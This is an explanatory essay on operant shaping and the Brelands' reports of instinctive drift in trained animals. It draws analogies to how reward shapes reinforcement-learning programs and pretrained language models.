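# Operant Shaping and the Misbehavior of Organisms as Precedents for Reward Used as an Instrument

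## Background: reinforcement, reward and what a learner brings to training

Operant shaping is a method of training in which the trainer rewards successive approximations to a behavior until the animal does something it would never have done unprompted. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner named the method, and trainers have since used it on species from pigeons to dolphins. It has also failed. Keller and Marian Breland, two former students of Skinner, reported that animals' well-trained acts gave way to instinctive ones even though the animals lost food as a result, and Skinner himself described hungry pigeons repeating useless movements that food had happened to follow. Engineers now use a numerical reward to train computer programs, including the language models behind chatbots. The animal cases therefore raise the practical question of how far what a program brings to training can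 override what the reward was meant to teach.

### Operant and Pavlovian conditioning

A dog scratches at the back door because somebody has opened the door each time it scratched. This is operant conditioning, also called instrumental conditioning, a form of learning in which behavior changes because of its consequences. The psychologist Edward Thorndike studied it in the 1890s by shutting cats in boxes with food in sight outside. A cat could get out by, for instance, clawing a string or loop. At first it scratched and bit at everything until it hit the catch by luck, but with repetition it escaped faster. In one example, the time fell from 300 seconds to 6 or 7.

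Pavlovian conditioning is learning in which a signal of food or danger comes to trigger a response, regardless of what the response achieves. A dog drools when it hears the tin opener, for example, though dinner arrives whether it drools or not. Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist, sounded a metronome shortly before feeding his dogs, and after several pairings the metronome alone made them salivate. Such responses are often useful, as when a rabbit that regularly hears a tone before a puff of air to the eye learns to close its inner eyelid ahead of the puff. But this usefulness is a product of evolution, and the animal keeps responding in situations where the response gains it nothing.

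Outside the laboratory, the two kinds of learning usually happen together. A trainer who feeds a dog for nosing a cupboard handle makes food a consequence of nosing. She also unintentionally makes the cupboard a signal of food, and signals of food elicit whatever behavior dogs tend to show toward food.

A reinforcer is an event, such as food, that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), a guide for amateurs, Skinner preferred the term "reinforcement" to "reward" because he thought readers were less likely to misunderstand it. Whether something is a reinforcer depends on its effect rather than the owner's intention. A biscuit that doesn't change a dog's behavior, perhaps because the dog has just eaten, is not a reinforcer for that dog at that moment.

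A contingency is a rule that makes a reward depend on a particular behavior. Skinner's later article *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957) describes the standard apparatus for creating one, a box in which a pigeon can peck a plastic disk and an electric circuit can bring a tray of grain within reach for about four seconds. Wiring the disk to the tray creates the contingency. A single feeding right after a peck is enough to raise a hungry bird's rate of pecking. If the experimenter disconnects the tray, the rate falls back to its old level or below it, a process psychologists call extinction.

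Extinction can be very slow. Most behavior is reinforced only some of the time, and intermittent reinforcement makes it more persistent. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, Skinner describes a pigeon that had been fed once per 900 pecks. After the food tray was disconnected, it pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours. A useless act that an animal keeps up for hours may therefore be left over from an earlier contingency, and an experimenter has to rule this out before attributing the act to instinct or accident.

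### Reward in machines

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that copies this arrangement. Its central object is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the 1960s, Donald Michie, an early British researcher in artificial intelligence, described a version made of matchboxes that played noughts and crosses. Each board position had its own box, which held beads whose colors stood for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used in play or removed beads from them, depending on the result. The mix of beads is the policy, the result of the game is the reward, and changing the beads is an update that makes rewarded actions more probable.

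In Michie's machine, a won game may contain a blunder that the opponent failed to exploit, and the blunder collects beads along with the good moves. Over thousands of games the blunder leads to more losses than wins and its beads dwindle, but over a few games luck can add to them. Deciding which earlier actions a reward strengthens is the problem of credit assignment. Some programs reduce the problem by giving recent actions more credit than distant ones. Others learn to estimate how promising each position is and credit moves that lead to better ones. An animal trainer has to handle it by timing. Skinner warned that even a one-second delay destroys much of a reinforcer's effect, and a dog that gets its biscuit late may have done something else in the meantime.

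Present-day systems replace the matchboxes with a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that together fix the probabilities. In a simple textbook case, each action has a strength, and a greater strength means a higher probability. The average change in the strength of action *a* after one trial is then

α × p(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where p(a) is the present probability of the action, r(a) the reward it brings, r̄ the average reward under the current policy, and α a small constant that sets the size of the step. Suppose that there are two actions, one earning 1 and the other earning 0. If the learner already takes the paying action half the time, the average push toward it is 0.25α. If the learner takes it once in a thousand trials, the push is about 0.001α, some 250 times weaker. An action with a probability of zero gets no push at all. Working algorithms are more elaborate, but they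 share the basic dependence: reward acts on what the learner already does, roughly in proportion to how often it does it. Trainers who shape an animal step by step are working around the same obstacle.

Animals can learn from far fewer trials than programs need. Park, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning*, therefore argue that current machine reinforcement learning resembles evolution more than operant conditioning. A rat learns to press a lever in a few trials, whereas a program that mastered the video game StarCraft II needed, by their account, sometimes more than 200 years of training. The contrast is fair for game-playing programs but less clear for a language model, which already has a great deal of behavior when reward training begins.

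### Pretraining and the prior repertoire

That behavior comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Training adjusts the network's numbers at each point in a very large body of writing, to make the word or word fragment that came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including proofs, computer code, apologies and flattery. Developers usually train it on examples of good answers before they introduce reward. The model then produces answers to a question, and a scorer rates them. The scorer may be a person, a second model trained on people's ratings, or a program that checks the final number in a mathematics problem. The update raises the probability of the words in the answers that scored well. The policy here is the probability of each next word given the text so far. A single score often covers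 an answer of many hundreds of words, and the simplest schemes spread it evenly over all of them, much as Michie's scheme gave beads to both good moves and blunders.

A learner's prior repertoire is what it tends to do before rewarded training begins. It consists of instinct and past learning in an animal, and of pretrained behavior in a language model. Thorndike's cats tried only some of the movements a cat can make. They clawed, scratched and bit, as cats do when confined, and the successful act came from these behaviors.

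A learner's existing behavior also interferes with training, as Skinner knew. He told his readers to expect that a dog, once it had begun to get food from them, would watch them intently and perhaps jump up on them, even though nobody had rewarded it for begging. He advised breaking up the begging at once, by never giving food while the dog was close to the trainer or facing him, because it would interfere with all later training. In his account, correct use of reward removes the begging in a few minutes, but there are harder cases in which the interfering behavior persists even when reward is used correctly.

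### Two readings of a reward

Skinner's first exercise for beginners is to get a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. The trainer rewards the dog for turning toward the cupboard, then only for moving nearer, then only for bringing its nose close to the handle. She rewards turning because a dog that faces the cupboard is likely to walk toward it, and she will stop rewarding it within a minute or two. It would be absurd to read that first reward as a literal statement of what the dog should achieve.

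Reading reward as goal specification means treating it as a literal statement of what the designer wants. Much of machine learning treats reward this way, and for good reason. A designer who wants a chess program to win rewards it only for winning, not for capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. On this reading, a reward is well chosen if a learner that maximized it would be doing what the designer wanted.

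The trainer with the cupboard treats reward as an instrument. She chooses it for the behavior it will produce in a given learner and judges it by what the dog does next, so the right reward depends on the dog. A dog that sits still has to be rewarded for any movement at all, while one already sniffing at the handle needs none of the early steps. A reward can describe the goal very badly and still be an excellent means to it. Food given only for touching the handle describes the goal exactly, but it teaches nothing to a dog that never goes near the cupboard.

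When training fails, a designer who treats reward as a statement of the goal looks for a mistake in that statement. If reward is instead an instrument for changing the learner, the designer may have specified the goal correctly but wrongly predicted how this learner would respond. Neither reading settles whether a trained agent comes to pursue reward for its own sake, and researchers disagree about this.

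### Drift, superstition and faulty proxies

People who write about reward going wrong tend to run together three failures that have different causes and call for different repairs.

Instinctive drift is the Brelands' term for a trained behavior giving way, with continued training, to an instinctive one from the animal's prior repertoire that delays or forfeits the reward, even though the contingency is correct. Skinner's begging dog would be an example if, weeks after learning to touch the handle, it began to leave the cupboard and paw at the trainer, and did so more and more even though it went unfed for it. Changing the contingency would not obviously help, since it already withholds food from begging. Drift is one form of misbehavior, a technical term for any persistent response that a reward schedule does not require and that loses the animal reward.

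Superstition can arise without such a conflict. A pedestrian presses the button at a crossing where the lights run on a timer. The lights change, as they would have anyway, and the pedestrian presses again the next day. The pressing grew stronger because reward happened to follow it, even though the reward did not depend on it, so psychologists also call this accidental reinforcement. It can also happen when the reward does depend on behavior. A dog that always circles once before touching the handle may go on circling, because the food follows both acts. These are errors in credit assignment. The pedestrian is not quite a pure case, however, because most buttons do work, and past experience with them is part of the prior repertoire. An observer at the crossing could not tell how much of the habit came from the accidental reinforcement and how much from that earlier experience.

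With a faulty proxy, the learner masters a real contingency, but the reward depends on the wrong thing. Skinner gives the example of a busy mother who answers her child only when the child raises its voice. As the child gets louder, she grows used to the new level and answers only louder calls, so the volume climbs again. Skinner remarks that she behaves as if somebody had assigned her to teach the child to be annoying. The child is learning normally, and neither instinct nor coincidence is needed to explain the behavior. The remedy is to change what the reward depends on, by answering calls at an acceptable volume and never the shouting.

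The cases differ in how the unwanted behavior affects the learner's reward. Shouting earns the child more attention. Pressing the dead button takes effort but doesn't affect the timing of the lights, while drifting leaves the dog without food.

A loss of reward does not prove drift, though. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* describes a schedule on which a pigeon earned food only for a peck that followed a pause of at least three minutes, and every earlier peck restarted the clock. Skinner reasoned that a bird that fell behind would grow hungrier and peck faster, and so earn even less. "Nothing but starvation lies ahead in that direction," he wrote, although the bird in the session he reported gained weight instead and brought the experiment to an end. A pigeon that did fall behind in this way would lose food under a contingency that worked exactly as the experimenter designed it, but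 it would do so by making the trained peck too often. To call a failure drift, an observer needs evidence that the intruding act came from the prior repertoire, for example that it resembles what the species does with food or that it appeared without ever having been reinforced.

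## How trainers shape behavior step by step

A reward can strengthen only what an animal does, so a trainer who wants an act that the animal never performs has no chance to reward it. *The Behavior of Organisms* (Skinner, 1938) describes a box in which a rat's press on a lever closed a switch and released a pellet of food. Skinner designed the box to run without him, at a time when most psychologists handled their rats throughout an experiment. He could leave the first press to chance because a hungry rat exploring a small box will press a lever sooner or later. Waiting does not work for an act like running up a wall, which a dog is unlikely ever to do on its own.

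### The discovery of shaping by hand

Skinner and his colleagues came to shaping during the Second World War, while training pigeons to guide bombs. Skinner's *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960) describes an early test at the University of Minnesota in the spring of 1940. The experimenters held a pigeon in a jacket so that it could move only its head and neck, and its head movements controlled the motors of a hoist. The bird rose when it lifted its head and traveled sideways when it moved its head to the side. As the experimenters pushed the apparatus across a room toward a bull's-eye on the far wall, the pigeon steered itself to the grain at the center. The apparatus turned a movement that any pigeon makes toward food into steering, so the bird did not have to learn a new movement.

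In *Reinforcement Today* (1958), Skinner recalled how he, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman decided to teach a pigeon to bowl in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. The bird was to knock a wooden ball toward some toy pins with a sideways swipe of its beak. They put the ball in the box and waited to reward the first swipe with food, but the bird did not swipe. Tired of waiting, they began to feed it for anything that faintly resembled a swipe, even looking at the ball, and then only for closer and closer versions. Within minutes the bird was driving the ball off the walls of the box.

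This account is one man's recollection, fifteen years later, of one bird. Still, the experimenters kept the same pigeon, food and intended act. They changed only the rule for giving food, and they did so while watching the bird.

### The procedure

Psychologists call step-by-step shaping successive approximation. The trainer chooses a target behavior and watches what the animal does unprompted. No animal does something exactly the same way twice. A dog's head height varies, for example, and a trainer who wants it high feeds the dog for the highest positions in its current range. The dog then carries its head higher on average, and its highest positions are above nearly all those it held at the start. The trainer stops rewarding the old heights and rewards the new ones. Each round of reward shifts the range to include variants that were too rare to reward before.

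*Function matters* (Dorey and Cox, 2018) describes a public demonstration that Skinner gave in 1952. A reporter from *Look* magazine challenged him to show that his method worked on a pet, brought a Dalmatian to the apartment of one of Skinner's students, and asked him to make the dog run up the wall. Twenty minutes later the dog was jumping up the wall. This was not a controlled test, and one dog's time doesn't show how long an average dog would take. But without training, the owner could have waited years and never seen the dog do this.

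Trainers usually judge by eye when to move to the next step. Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, had to write down their rules to train 254 shelter puppies uniformly. In their first experiment, a puppy had to sit for one second to earn a piece of hot dog. After three successful sits in a row, the trainer required three seconds more, and after two failures in a row, three seconds less. If a puppy alternated between success and failure, the required time stayed the same.

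Their second experiment used more steps. The trainer first fed a puppy for touching her palm with its nose while the palm held food, which most puppies do at once. Next it had to touch the empty palm, then a ball in her hand, then the same ball fixed to a cone she was holding. She then put the cone on the floor, took the ball away, and stood instead of kneeling. From the eighth step on, the puppy still had to touch the cone, but the trainer moved farther away, until at the seventeenth step she was almost six meters from it. As with the dog at the cupboard, she used each early reward only to get the puppy to the next step.

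Even when the steps are small, the animal must first do something the trainer can reward. Of the 306 puppies that entered the three experiments, Gilchrist and colleagues excluded 41 that failed to complete the first step within 25 minutes. Their results therefore describe only puppies that completed that step.

Lowering the criterion matters as much as raising it. If the criterion is too far beyond what the animal currently does, no attempt is rewarded, which for the animal is the same as extinction. In *Directional Selection of Response Numerosity*, an experiment that rewarded pigeons for longer and longer runs of pecks, some birds stopped responding once their average run had become long. By contrast, *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* describes a schedule that required a three-minute pause before each rewarded peck. Skinner adjusted the length of the pause as the amount of food the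 bird obtained changed, and so kept a pigeon responding day and night for about two months.

Longer performances are chains of acts, and trainers often teach the last act first. To teach a dog to fetch a towel from a cupboard, a trainer might start by feeding it for dropping the towel into her hand. She then adds the earlier acts one at a time: carrying the towel a few steps, picking it up from an open shelf, and finally opening the cupboard door. Each new act is followed by one that already leads to food, so the sight of the towel becomes a reward for opening the door.

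While an act is new, the trainer rewards every instance that meets the criterion. Once the act is reliable, she rewards it less and less often, which trainers call thinning. Thinning saves food and keeps the animal hungry enough to work. It also makes the act more likely to continue without reward, as with Skinner's pigeon that kept pecking for hours after the food stopped.

### The clicker

Shaping depends on rewarding the animal at the right instant, and food usually takes too long to deliver. In his 1951 article on teaching animals, Skinner therefore advised readers to make a sound at the moment of success and follow it with food. He preferred a sound because, as Dorey and Cox explain, an animal can hear it from a distance and while facing any direction. Before training begins, the trainer pairs the sound with food several times. The sound then becomes a conditioned, or secondary, reinforcer,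 which strengthens behavior only because food has followed it in the past. Most trainers now use a clicker, a small metal noisemaker, but any brief signal will work. Skinner used the flash of the photographer's camera to train the Dalmatian.

The click works by Pavlovian conditioning because it signals food, and trainers use it for an operant purpose. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities* (Paredes-Ramos, Diaz-Morales and colleagues, 2020) cites a rat experiment on why such a signal might matter. Rats that waited five seconds for their food needed a median of 580 trials to learn a discrimination, while rats that got an immediate signal that food was coming needed about 20.

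The clicker mostly hasn't done as well in dog training as one would expect from this. Gilchrist and colleagues randomly assigned puppies to three groups. One group heard a click before each piece of hot dog, another heard the trainer say "chee", and the third got only the food. Before training, the sound groups had 20 pairings of sound and food, and the third group ate 20 pieces without either sound.

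| What the puppies learned | Puppies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To sit for longer and longer | 89 | Food alone beat the word by about three quarters of a standard deviation; the clicker fell between them and did not differ reliably from either |
| To touch a cone farther and farther from the trainer | 75 | No reliable difference |
| To touch particular blocks in a row of five | 90 | No reliable difference |

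The experiments were large enough to detect medium and large effects, but they could have missed a small benefit. One trainer taught every puppy, and she knew which method she was using. But the result agrees with most earlier trials. Dorey and Cox reviewed the few controlled comparisons up to 2017 and found that horses and dogs learned no faster with a clicker or similar signal. Dwarf goats did learn faster with a tone, but they also heard a different tone after each mistake, which may explain the improvement. Paredes-Ramos and colleagues later found that piglets learned to fetch in fewer trials with a clicker than with a word. The same piglets then did worse at choosing the correct object, and the study had no food-only group.

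The usual explanation, that food came quickly enough in these trials to leave the click no delay to bridge, can't fully account for the results. In the sitting experiment, Gilchrist and colleagues measured an average wait of about three seconds for puppies in the food-only group. If Skinner was right that a one-second delay seriously weakens reinforcement, a well-timed click should have given a clear advantage. Perhaps the trainer's hand moving toward the treats already signaled food, so that the food-only puppies also had a learned reinforcer, though an unplanned one. None of the experiments tested this.

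It is also unclear how the click works when it has an effect. Trainers often describe it as a marker that singles out the successful act in the animal's memory. Dorey and Cox point out that the laboratory evidence for marking comes from signals that are surprising, have no connection with food, and follow right and wrong responses alike. A trainer's click is familiar, predicts food, and follows only right responses, so it looks much more like an ordinary learned reinforcer. Some evidence supports that reading. In one of the trials they review, dogs that still heard the click after the food stopped took longer to give up touching a cone than dogs that got neither click nor food.

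The clicker is useful when food can't arrive in time. *Effect of Attentional Bias on the 3D Rotated Objects Recognition Ability* (2023) used one despite the known negative results, because the dogs had to touch a target far from the owner who was handing out the food. Shaping needs prompt feedback, and a trainer who stands beside the dog with food in her hand may be able to provide it without a clicker.

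### A formula for raising the criterion

Shaping would be hard to study properly if it depended on a trainer's feel for the animal. In *Shaping by automated tracking of an arbitrary operant response*, Pear and Legris (1987) used a computer instead of a trainer. It tracked the position of a pigeon's head and gave food as the head came closer to an invisible sphere, three centimeters across, at an arbitrary point in the chamber. All three birds quickly learned to put their heads there. With only three birds and no comparison group, the study demonstrates that the method can work but doesn't test it against another. It does show that continuous measurement and a rule for moving the criterion were enough to shape this response without a trainer's intuition.

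The best-known formal rule for shaping is the percentile schedule, which rewards a response if it ranks high enough among the learner's own recent responses. The psychologist John Platt developed it in the 1970s. *Shaping in the 21st century* (Galbicka, 1994) proposed it as a way for teachers and therapists to shape behavior consistently, regardless of who the trainer was.

Suppose that a trainer wants her dog to sit for longer, and that she wants to reward about 30% of its sits. She writes down the last nine durations and sorts them: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 13 seconds. The dog will earn food for its next sit if it lasts longer than the seventh value from the bottom, which is 8 seconds. Nine values leave ten gaps in which a new one can fall, counting the gaps below the lowest and above the highest. If the dog's behavior is stable and each sit is independent of the last, the new sit is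 equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, however wide or narrow the gaps are in seconds. Three of the gaps lie above the seventh value, so the chance of a reward is three in ten. In general, if *m* is the number of recent responses and the new one has to beat the *k*-th lowest of them, the fraction of responses that earn a reward is

w = 1 − k/(m + 1)

If m = 9 and k = 7, then w = 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. A trainer who wants to reward a given fraction w of responses can solve for k = (m + 1)(1 − w).

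If the dog now sits for 9 seconds, it eats, and the trainer adds the new value to the list and drops the oldest. If the oldest was the 3, the seventh-lowest value is now 9, and the dog has to do slightly better next time. If the dog tires and sits for shorter times, the long sits drop off the list within nine trials and the requirement falls automatically. An improving dog beats the requirement more than three times in ten, so it eats more often.

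Trainers who judge progress by eye tend to wait until an animal succeeds almost every time and then raise the criterion sharply. Food becomes plentiful, then suddenly scarce, and animals give up during the scarce periods. The percentile schedule keeps the food supply roughly steady by adjusting the criterion slightly after every response.

When the list holds nine responses (*m* = 9), the trainer can set the reward rate only in steps of ten percentage points. A longer list allows finer steps, but it includes older behavior and so adapts more slowly when the animal changes. The rule also works only if an observer can rank the responses. For a disabled client learning to drink through a straw, Galbicka suggested ranking the component acts, from holding the glass to sucking on the straw, and scoring each attempt from one to five.

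In *Response acquisition*, Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993) tried a version of the schedule on 30 rats. Each rat could press the left of two levers any number of times, then end the trial by pressing the right one. At first, one trial in three brought food regardless of what the rat had done, and the rats averaged about three left presses per trial. The experimenters then set a target of 12 left presses. A run of presses earned food if it was closer to 12 than about two thirds of the runs on the same side of the target in the rat's last 24 trials. Over about 20 sessions, the average run rose to just over 10, and 29 of the 30 rats ended up making runs near the target.

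The longer runs earned the rats no extra food. The schedule graded each rat against itself, so the chance of food stayed at about one in three per trial whether the runs were long or short. A rat that pressed left once and then right on every trial would have eaten just as often per trial for far less work, and would have completed many more trials in a session. Most of the rats pressed faster as their runs grew, but seldom fast enough to make up the difference, so their food came more slowly than before. One rat reached the target and then slid back to short runs, which restored its earlier rate of food. The behavior of the other 29 followed the local rule, under which a run nearer to 12 was more likely to earn food at that moment, even though for most of them this meant getting food more slowly overall.

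A designer who read this schedule as a statement of the goal would have worked out which policy earned the most food and predicted runs of one press. A trainer who saw it as an instrument for shaping behavior would have correctly predicted runs of about 12. The rats earned less food than they could have, but this was not misbehavior, because the long runs were what the schedule rewarded.

The same experiment partly tests the idea that shaping needs variation to select from. Among rats that learned fairly quickly, those whose runs varied more at first got halfway to the target sooner, with correlations of about −0.5 between variability and learning time. For the strictest criterion the relation disappeared or reversed, though few rats met it and the figures are unreliable. Variable behavior seems to help an animal get started, but settling on a precise target may require something else.

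### Rewarding novelty

Shaping depends on variation in behavior, and a trainer can try to reward that variation directly. Karen Pryor, who later did much to popularize the clicker, did this with two rough-toothed porpoises and reported the results with Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly in *The Creative Porpoise* (1969). In each session the trainers rewarded a different response from the ones they had rewarded before. Mostly they waited for something new and rewarded it, but when the second porpoise kept repeating a few responses, they interrupted the repetition by shaping particular acts, such as a tail walk. Both animals came to produce acts that nobody had previously seen in the species. The trainers kept full records for the second porpoise, which suddenly produced four new kinds of response in one session.

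The experiment used only two porpoises, and trainers had to decide on the spot what counted as new. It also does not prove that an animal can produce any behavior at all, since the porpoises did only what their bodies and habits made possible. But it does extend what a reward can be used for. The trainers had no target in mind for most of the new acts, and an act they rewarded with fish in one session earned nothing in the next. If they had kept rewarding any one of those acts, the porpoise would probably have repeated it.

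### The Brelands' optimistic report

By then Keller and Marian Breland had made shaping a business, founding Animal Behavior Enterprises in 1947 to train animals for advertising and shows. Their first report to psychologists, *A Field of Applied Animal Psychology* (1951), described acts like Priscilla the Fastidious Pig, who turned on a radio, ate breakfast at a table, put dirty clothes in a hamper, pushed a vacuum cleaner around, and picked the sponsor's feed over its competitors'. The Brelands claimed that principles from the laboratory could control behavior outside it in a wide range of species.

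Priscilla was good evidence that a trainer could build a long chain of acts that no pig would perform unprompted, and that the pig could still perform it in front of a crowd. She was weaker evidence for the general claim, because a firm that sells animal acts keeps the ones that work. A list of its successful shows leaves out the acts its trainers abandoned and gives little idea of what happens to an act after months of daily performance. The Brelands kept training animals, and ten years later they published a second report, about acts that had broken down.

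## The Brelands' reports of trained behavior breaking down

By 1961 Keller and Marian Breland had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos, raccoons, porpoises and whales. The animals performed in zoos, museums, department stores, trade fairs and television commercials, and the business covered its costs. But some acts kept failing, and *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes five of these failures at length for psychologists. Its title plays on Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms*.

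In most of the cases, the animal had already learned to earn its food when another behavior began to get in the way, so the problem was not slow learning.

### A chicken that danced

The Brelands wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half of the birds began scratching at the platform, as chickens do when looking for food, and the scratching became more persistent as the trainers lengthened the wait. About another quarter developed other habits, such as pecking at spots. The trainers dropped their plan and presented the scratching as a dance. In the finished exhibit, a bantam walked out of its compartment, pulled a rubber loop that started a four-note tune, and stepped onto a disk. It then scratched round and round, about twice a second, for 15 seconds, until the feeder operated.

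To get food, the chicken only had to keep its weight on the disk for 15 seconds. In a working day of about three hours, one chicken could make more than 10,000 unnecessary scratches. This scratching "dance" took effort but didn't lose the bird any food, so it is not misbehavior in the technical sense.

Breland and Breland allowed that superstition might explain this case, since food always arrived while the bird was scratching. If hungry chickens scratch a great deal anyway, superstition could also explain why so many birds settled on the same useless act, because reward mostly strengthens what a learner already does. In that case, instinct supplied the scratching and accidental reinforcement kept it going, but the exhibit cannot show how much each contributed.

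### The raccoon and the pigs

For another display, the Brelands wanted a raccoon to put money in a piggy bank. The animal was tame and eager, and they expected no trouble. It easily learned to pick up a coin for food. They then introduced a five-inch metal box and fed the raccoon only when it dropped the coin inside. The raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When they required two coins for each feeding, it spent seconds and sometimes minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse with time, and the display was never practical.

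The Brelands wrote that the rubbing increased even though it was not rewarded. But whenever the raccoon let go of both coins, food followed a long bout of rubbing, so accidental reinforcement may have played some part. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the raccoon would have eaten sooner if it had dropped the coins right away.

In a similar task, a pig had to pick up large wooden coins, carry them several feet to a bank and deposit them, usually four or five for each feeding. The trainers had built this up from a single coin near the bank. At first the pig ran for each coin, carried it straight to the bank and ran back for the next. Over weeks or months it slowed down. It might still run eagerly to fetch a coin, but on the way back it would drop the coin, push it along with its snout, pick it up, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes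 to move four coins some six feet, which was too slow to get enough food in a day. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

The Brelands first suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough, so they made the pigs much hungrier. The rooting continued and grew stronger. They concluded that greater hunger intensifies such behavior, but they describe trying this only with the pigs. The rooting had already been getting worse every day, and they had no pigs that were less hungry for comparison, so hunger may have intensified the rooting or simply failed to stop it. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that the pigs dawdled because they did not want the food enough.

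If hunger did strengthen the rooting, it also created a trap. A slower pig earned less food, grew hungrier and rooted more.

The raccoon and the pigs had almost the same task, taking coins to a container to get food, but they failed at it differently. The raccoon rubbed and dipped the coins as raccoons do when they "wash" food, while the pigs rooted at them. Accidental reinforcement alone does not explain why each animal came to handle coins the way its species handles food. Anatomy explains some of the difference, since a pig has no hands to rub coins with, but a pig could have delayed in many other ways, and one pig after another rooted.

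### Capsules and a baseball

In a vending exhibit, a light came on and a chicken pulled a loop, which released a plastic capsule with a small toy inside. The capsule rolled down a 16-inch slide and stopped near the end, where one or two straight pecks would knock it out to the customer and earn the bird food. Most chickens learned this quickly. But after knocking out a few capsules, some began to grab them, drag them back into the cage and pound them on the floor. They got no food for a capsule in the cage, yet some birds dragged in more than half of the capsules.

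It is unclear how common the grabbing and shaking was. Breland and Breland wrote that "a good 20%" of the chickens failed at the task, but also that most birds began doing this once the capsules rolled. Perhaps most birds did it at times and a fifth did it too often to be usable, but the Brelands did not explain the difference.

The birds first trained with capsules that lay still, and they pecked these off the slide without trouble. The grabbing almost always began after the capsules started to roll, which suggests that the movement triggered it. This is the closest thing in the paper to an experiment, because the same birds behaved differently toward the same object. But the trainers added the loop and the light at the same stage, and the birds had more practice by then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of movement. The case is stronger evidence against superstition, because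 a bird that dragged a capsule into the cage got no food for it.

The baseball act used a cage about four feet long beside a miniature field. A chicken pulled a loop at one end of the cage, and if it pulled hard enough, a small bat swung at a ball. When the ball got past the toy players and hit the back fence, a feeder at the other end of the cage delivered food. After the chickens had learned the act well, the Brelands tried removing the cage for photography. As soon as the ball moved, the birds jumped onto the field, chased it, knocked it to the floor and pecked it in every direction, and the trainers had to put the cage back. The birds had never been able to reach the ball before, so food could not have strengthened an earlier chase, even by accident.

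This breakdown came as soon as the cage was gone rather than over months, so it is a poor example of gradual drift. But it suggests that the chickens already had a strong tendency to chase the ball, and that the cage had hidden it from the trainers.

The Brelands also listed several failures without describing them in detail. Hamsters in a glass case stopped working after four or five feedings, cats would not leave the feeder, and rabbits would not go to it. Porpoises and whales swallowed the balls and inner tubes used in their acts. Many species were hard to train to vocalize for food, and cows were hard to train to kick. Some of these failures differ from the pigs', since a cow that never learns to kick has no trained act to drift away from. Hoofed animals also didn't work appreciably harder when hungrier. This may partly explain why extra hunger did not speed up the pigs, which are hoofed,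 though it would not explain why they rooted more.

### The principle of instinctive drift

Breland and Breland proposed a single principle for these cases, instinctive drift. They expected it wherever an animal has strong instinctive behaviors close to the act it has learned, and they summarized it as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior."

The Brelands based their explanation on the form of the intruding acts and on the effort and delay they involved. Chickens in nature often scratch before they eat. Hammering a capsule resembles breaking open a seed pod or killing a grub, and a raccoon's rubbing might remove the shell of a crayfish. Pigs root for food. The trainers had taught none of these acts, but each is part of how the species gets food. The intruding acts also took more effort than the trained ones and delayed the food, though nothing in the arrangement required either.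 A theory that animals settle on the least effortful way of getting food would have predicted the opposite.

The principle is better at predicting what an animal will drift toward than whether it will drift. Someone who knew how pigs and raccoons eat could have predicted what each would do with a coin. But the Brelands gave no measure of how strong an instinct must be, or how close to the trained act, for drift to occur. Judging an instinct's strength by whether drift occurred would be circular. The principle also does not explain how an act that brings no food can start to replace one that does, a question psychologists later studied in the laboratory.

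The Brelands blamed their surprise on three assumptions that they thought behaviorists made without stating them:

- An animal comes to the laboratory as a virtual blank slate.
- Differences between species are insignificant.
- An experimenter can condition any response to any stimulus about equally well.

The contrast between the raccoon and the pigs counts against the idea that species hardly differ. The Brelands' trouble conditioning kicking and vocalizing is more direct evidence against the claim that all responses are about equally easy to condition. After 14 years of training animals, they concluded that nobody could adequately understand, predict or control a species' behavior without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and ecological niche.

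### What the case reports can establish

The failures were so large that, as the Brelands rightly said, their diagnosis did not depend on subtle statistics. A pig, for example, came to take ten minutes over a job it had once done briskly. The Brelands also had a commercial reason to make the acts work, so they probably did not give up on a profitable display that a small correction would have saved. The rooting recurred in successive pigs, so it is unlikely to have been a peculiarity of one animal.

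The Brelands' evidence is much weaker on how often drift occurs. They chose their examples "more or less at random" from a large number of failures, not from all the animals they trained. Their figure of 6,000 animals covers the whole business, so we can't tell from it how many pigs carried coins, how many of those slowed down, or how many other acts ran for years without trouble. They give percentages for the chickens but not the number of birds, and the raccoon example involves only one animal. Adding the successes from their 1951 report would not give a failure rate either.

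The Brelands were running a business and did not set up control conditions. For example, they did not train one group of pigs with easier requirements, or compare coins with objects of another shape while holding the food and the training constant. Their reports establish that well-learned behavior can break down in this way. They are also good evidence that the species' feeding behavior was involved, but not of which part of the training triggered it.

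### Skinner's reply and Marian Breland's account

In *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), Skinner denied that any reputable student of animal behavior had ever held the three assumptions. He argued that evolution and an individual's experience both shape behavior, and that psychologists should find out by experiment which controls a given act. He considered the origin of an act important because it affects how a trainer can change it.

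Skinner's denial doesn't quite answer the Brelands, because they had called the assumptions tacit, and people can work by an assumption they would reject if somebody stated it. The Brelands, both former students of Skinner, had written that nothing in their behaviorist background prepared them for these failures.

Skinner also described laboratory habits that could easily lead a student to assume that species differences matter little. Experimenters choose signals that do not set off disruptive behavior, responses that the species can repeat quickly without tiring, and reinforcers that work. They do not usually reward a pigeon for tripping a toggle switch, for example. He reported that, with these precautions, results look remarkably similar across species. The Brelands had less choice, because a bank display needs an animal that handles coins.

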